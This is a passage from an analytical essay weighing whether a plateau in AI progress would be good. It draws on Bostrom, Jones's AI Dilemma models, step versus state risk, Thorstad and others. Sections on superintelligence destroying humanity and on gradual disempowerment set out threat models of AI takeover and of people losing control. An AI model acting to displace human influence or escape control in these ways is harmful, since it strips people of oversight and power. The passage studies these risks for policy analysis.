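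Bostrom argues that a long delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk of extinction, even though these numbers seem to show that a plateau would be a disaster. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that future, while extinction would eliminate all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least ten million years. By the same reasoning, a plateau of three hundred years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one in three million.

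The verdict reverses if the plateau never ends. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, a badly flawed form of advanced civilisation, and the later ruin of a good one. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as productivity and control over nature close to the physical maximum. A permanent plateau would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone living through it was content.

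People who care only about those now alive should worry about a plateau of thirty years, but they have little further reason to care whether it lasts three hundred years or three million. People who count all possible lives should hardly mind a delay of three hundred years but should dread a permanent one. The two groups disagree about whether it is good to create happy people who would otherwise never exist, and evidence about AI cannot settle that.

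### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The paper appeared in a journal the following year as *The AI Dilemma*. Jones measures the value of a year of life at consumption c with the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

or ū + ln c when γ = 1. Being dead has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. The exponent γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When a person's consumption doubles, another dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

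Jones sets ū from the amounts Americans accept for risking their lives, which imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. If present consumption is 1 and γ is 2, ū is 7 and the utility function is 7 − 1/c. A year of life has a utility of 6 today and could never have more than 7, even with infinite wealth. Nobody with these preferences should therefore accept more than a 1-in-7 chance of death to become infinitely rich. If γ is 1, utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth can justify almost any risk of death.

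In Jones's simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year of use. If γ is 1, the best policy is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one-third chance of killing everyone. If γ is 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the best policy in both cases is never to use the AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

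His second model treats the danger as a single gamble and includes medical progress. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Growth of 10 percent | Growth of 10 percent and longer lives | Infinite income at once | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 percent | 57.2 percent | 93.4 percent | 95.1 percent |
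| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 30.4 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.9 percent |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite income justifies little more risk than 10 percent growth does, but longer life justifies far more than either. Extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do, so people can weigh them directly against the chance of dying.

Discounting the future much less makes this difference larger. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite income alone then falls to 3.1 percent, because more of the future is at stake, but it rises to 91 percent if AI also halves the death rate. Part of that rise comes from assuming a constant birth rate, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In an example where the same number of people are born every year, Jones gets a limit of 50 percent for doubling life expectancy.

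His comparison world resembles a comfortable plateau, with growth of 2 percent a year and no risk of extinction. Other plateaus would change the answer. The next table shows the results of his formula for them, with γ at 2 and AI that brings infinite income.

| The plateau compared with AI | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Incomes grow 2 percent a year, as Jones assumes | 7.1 percent |
| Incomes grow only 0.5 percent a year | 11.4 percent |
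| The plateau has a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, which AI would remove | 11.7 percent |
| AI halves the death rate and the plateau does not | 30.4 percent |
| Both AI and the plateau halve the death rate | 6.1 percent |

If people could halve the death rate with limited AI during a plateau, the strongest reason for gambling on more advanced AI would disappear. Slower growth makes a plateau less attractive, but not enough to justify a large risk.

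Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people think a chance of extinction is much worse. Those people should accept less risk than his tables allow. He also leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes it, and an August 2025 correction showed that pausing is the best choice in some of its cases.

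### Step risk and state risk

The arrival of a superintelligence that might destroy humanity is a step risk, which people face once, during a transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, which builds up for as long as people live with nuclear weapons. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and notes that Toby Ord calls a step risk a "transition risk".

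If the yearly state risk is h, it adds up to the same danger as a single gamble with risk p after

t = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − h)

years. At 0.1 percent a year, a plateau matches a 10 percent gamble in about 105 years. At 1 percent a year it does so in ten and a half years, and at 0.01 percent it takes more than a thousand.

The middle case is close to Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about 10 percent. His figures for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and everything else combine to about 9 percent, or a little under 0.1 percent a year. But his 10 percent allows for the possibility that very capable AI never arrives, so he must put the risk higher if it is built. These figures are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions.

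### Whether a plateau only postpones the gamble

If a plateau ends with someone building superintelligence, people face both the state risk of the plateau and the risk of the transition. Suppose the state risk is 0.1 percent a year and superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives. Humanity would then have a 90 percent chance of surviving an immediate transition, but only a 67 percent chance of surviving a three-century plateau followed by the same transition.

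This comparison understates the case for a plateau if waiting makes the transition safer. According to Bostrom's summary of Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the state risk. If safety research reduces the danger of the transition by about 2 percent a year, and the aim is for humanity to survive both risks, waiting is worthwhile until that danger falls to 4.8 percent.

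| Danger of the transition today | Survival if it happens now | Survival with the best wait | Survival after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 92 percent, after 37 years | 74 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 85 percent, after 118 years | 74 percent |

If superintelligence built today would have a 50 percent chance of being fatal, even a very long plateau improves the odds of survival. If the chance is 10 percent, a short plateau helps slightly and a long one does harm. Whether a plateau is good therefore depends on this risk, and experts' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten.

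Whether a plateau would be good also depends on how much safety research people could do during it. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. On a plateau they would have only weaker systems, whose flaws might differ from those of the eventual superintelligence. People could still use the time to improve security, laws and agreements between countries.

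Waiting could make the transition more dangerous. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms improve during a pause in AI development, lifting the pause could cause an explosive advance that is riskier than steady progress. A natural plateau would pose the same danger if a single missing idea held AI back while computers became much cheaper.

The case for hurrying also depends on state risk falling after a successful transition. A trustworthy superintelligence might prevent wars and stop pandemics early. But if several governments each had one, they might keep threatening each other, and an early transition would add a step risk without removing much state risk.

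Some plateaus would not lead to superintelligence. They might never end, or they might end when people found another route to radical change, such as brain emulation, which would bring its own dangers. It is more reasonable to assume that a plateau only postpones the gamble on superintelligence if it is caused by a temporary shortage of money than if it is caused by centuries of shrinking research.

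### The danger of standing still

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise economic models, such as Jones's, in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If risky technology already exists, faster progress can reduce danger by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

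In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) observe that faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.5 percent annual risk of existential catastrophe. If this takes 100 years, the total risk is 39 percent. Doubling the speed reduces the total risk to 22 percent, and halving the speed raises it to 63 percent. If progress stops partway through, humanity remains exposed to that risk until a catastrophe occurs.

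In an "existential risk Kuznets curve", risk rises as a society develops and later falls because richer people give up more consumption for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that if risk follows this curve, faster growth can increase the danger each year but reduce the number of dangerous years.

Faster growth does not reduce every risk. If the danger comes from carrying out certain experiments, doing them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) that appears to come from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. If rushed experiments are more dangerous, faster growth increases the total risk. Permanent stagnation would avoid the most advanced experiments altogether. By the passage's reasoning, the safest growth rate may be limited but is above zero if there is any state risk.

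MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* without a formal model. If progress had stopped at the technology of the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning fossil fuels, because no clean energy source could replace them. A future society might likewise stop advancing after learning to make engineered viruses cheaply but before learning to protect itself against them.

This argument is strongest against a plateau where most research slows down. In a world of mature tools, AI could stall while other technologies kept improving, and people could use growing incomes to pay for vaccines, safer laboratories and better early warning. They would get much of the protection that Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect from growth, without the step to superintelligence. They would get little of that protection if the population shrank and discoveries became much harder. Aschenbrenner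 warned in his original 2020 paper that even short stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's future, but also that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the returns to research diminish fast enough.

Critics doubt that growth would reduce risk in time. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter objects that a low-risk society might have to pass through a period of very high risk, a "risk mountain", before it became safer, in which case stagnation might be better. Superintelligence could be the point of highest risk. Another objection, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Growth would not remove that fear, and the richer side could afford more weapons.

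*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers the possibility that economic growth raises the yearly chance of extinction in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. If a plateau started with a risk of 0.1 percent a year and each doubling of income added another 0.1 percentage points, then with 2 percent growth humanity would have about a 20 percent chance of surviving three centuries, compared with 74 percent if the risk stayed constant. A growing plateau would therefore be safer than a stagnant one only if safety spending reduced risk faster than growth added it.

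### Thorstad's doubts about a brief time of perils

Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* that people who think existential risk is high need this idea to be true if they also claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

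Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. If r never changes, the expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 10 percent per century, humanity can expect about nine more centuries. Removing all risk from the present century would add only one century's worth of value on average, because the danger would return in the next. To expect to last a billion years, humanity would need to bring the risk down to roughly one in ten million per century and keep it there.

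Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. He objects that models like Aschenbrenner's treat consumption as the source of danger. That fits climate change fairly well, but people who expect a catastrophe mostly worry about technologies such as engineered viruses and AI, which may become more dangerous with further progress. A richer society would also have to reduce the risk by a factor of about a million, and evidence that rich countries clean up their air does not show that it would.

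Supporters can answer that a trustworthy superintelligence might achieve such a reduction where gradual growth could not. On this view, the value of the long future depends on the same technology that may threaten it. Someone who wants a very long future would also have a reason to oppose a permanent plateau, but not to rush.

If Thorstad is right, both halves of Bostrom's impersonal verdict become weaker. Humanity would probably not last a billion years even with superintelligence, so a permanent plateau would sacrifice much less than Bostrom supposes. A delay of three centuries would also matter more, since it could take up a third of the time humanity has left. Whether such a delay was good or bad would then depend in large part on how well people lived during it, even for someone who counts every possible life.

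### Harms that weak links do not slow

As Jones warned, weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its harms, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. To illustrate this with his production function, suppose electricity makes up 5 percent of costs and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.3. If AI made electricity free and unlimited, output would rise by 2.2 percent. If an attack cut the supply by 90 percent, output would fall by about 65 percent for as long as the cut lasted. One month of this would reduce that year's output by over 5 percent, more than twice the yearly gain from free, unlimited electricity.

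Backup generators and emergency repairs would reduce the damage, and defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. But an economy growing at an ordinary 2 percent can still become more dangerous as AI tools spread, so steady growth is not evidence that a plateau is safe. If AI raised the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the chance of surviving three centuries would fall from 74 to 55 percent.

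### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without an attack or a superintelligence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, leaders have less reason to care what people want. Each replacement may make sense to the firm or country making it, which may otherwise fall behind its rivals.

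The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their income from AI can spend it lobbying for laws that favour further automation. A government that raises most of its revenue from those companies depends less on taxing its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do, and so has less to fear from unhappy voters.

A plateau offers some protection because people still do essential work. Nurses, electricians and builders can strike, and the state still needs their taxes. But political power also depends on information and force, and limited AI may be enough to replace many of the censors, police and soldiers whose refusal to obey has brought down governments. People may also let AI choose what they read, whom they hire and how they vote because it is convenient.

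Kulveit and colleagues expect this process to go furthest when AI can replace people in nearly everything, so their argument is stronger against a slow transition than against a lasting plateau. A plateau would also give people more time to notice the loss and reverse it, provided they still had elections, courts and a free press that didn't need the approval of the companies and officials running the AI systems.
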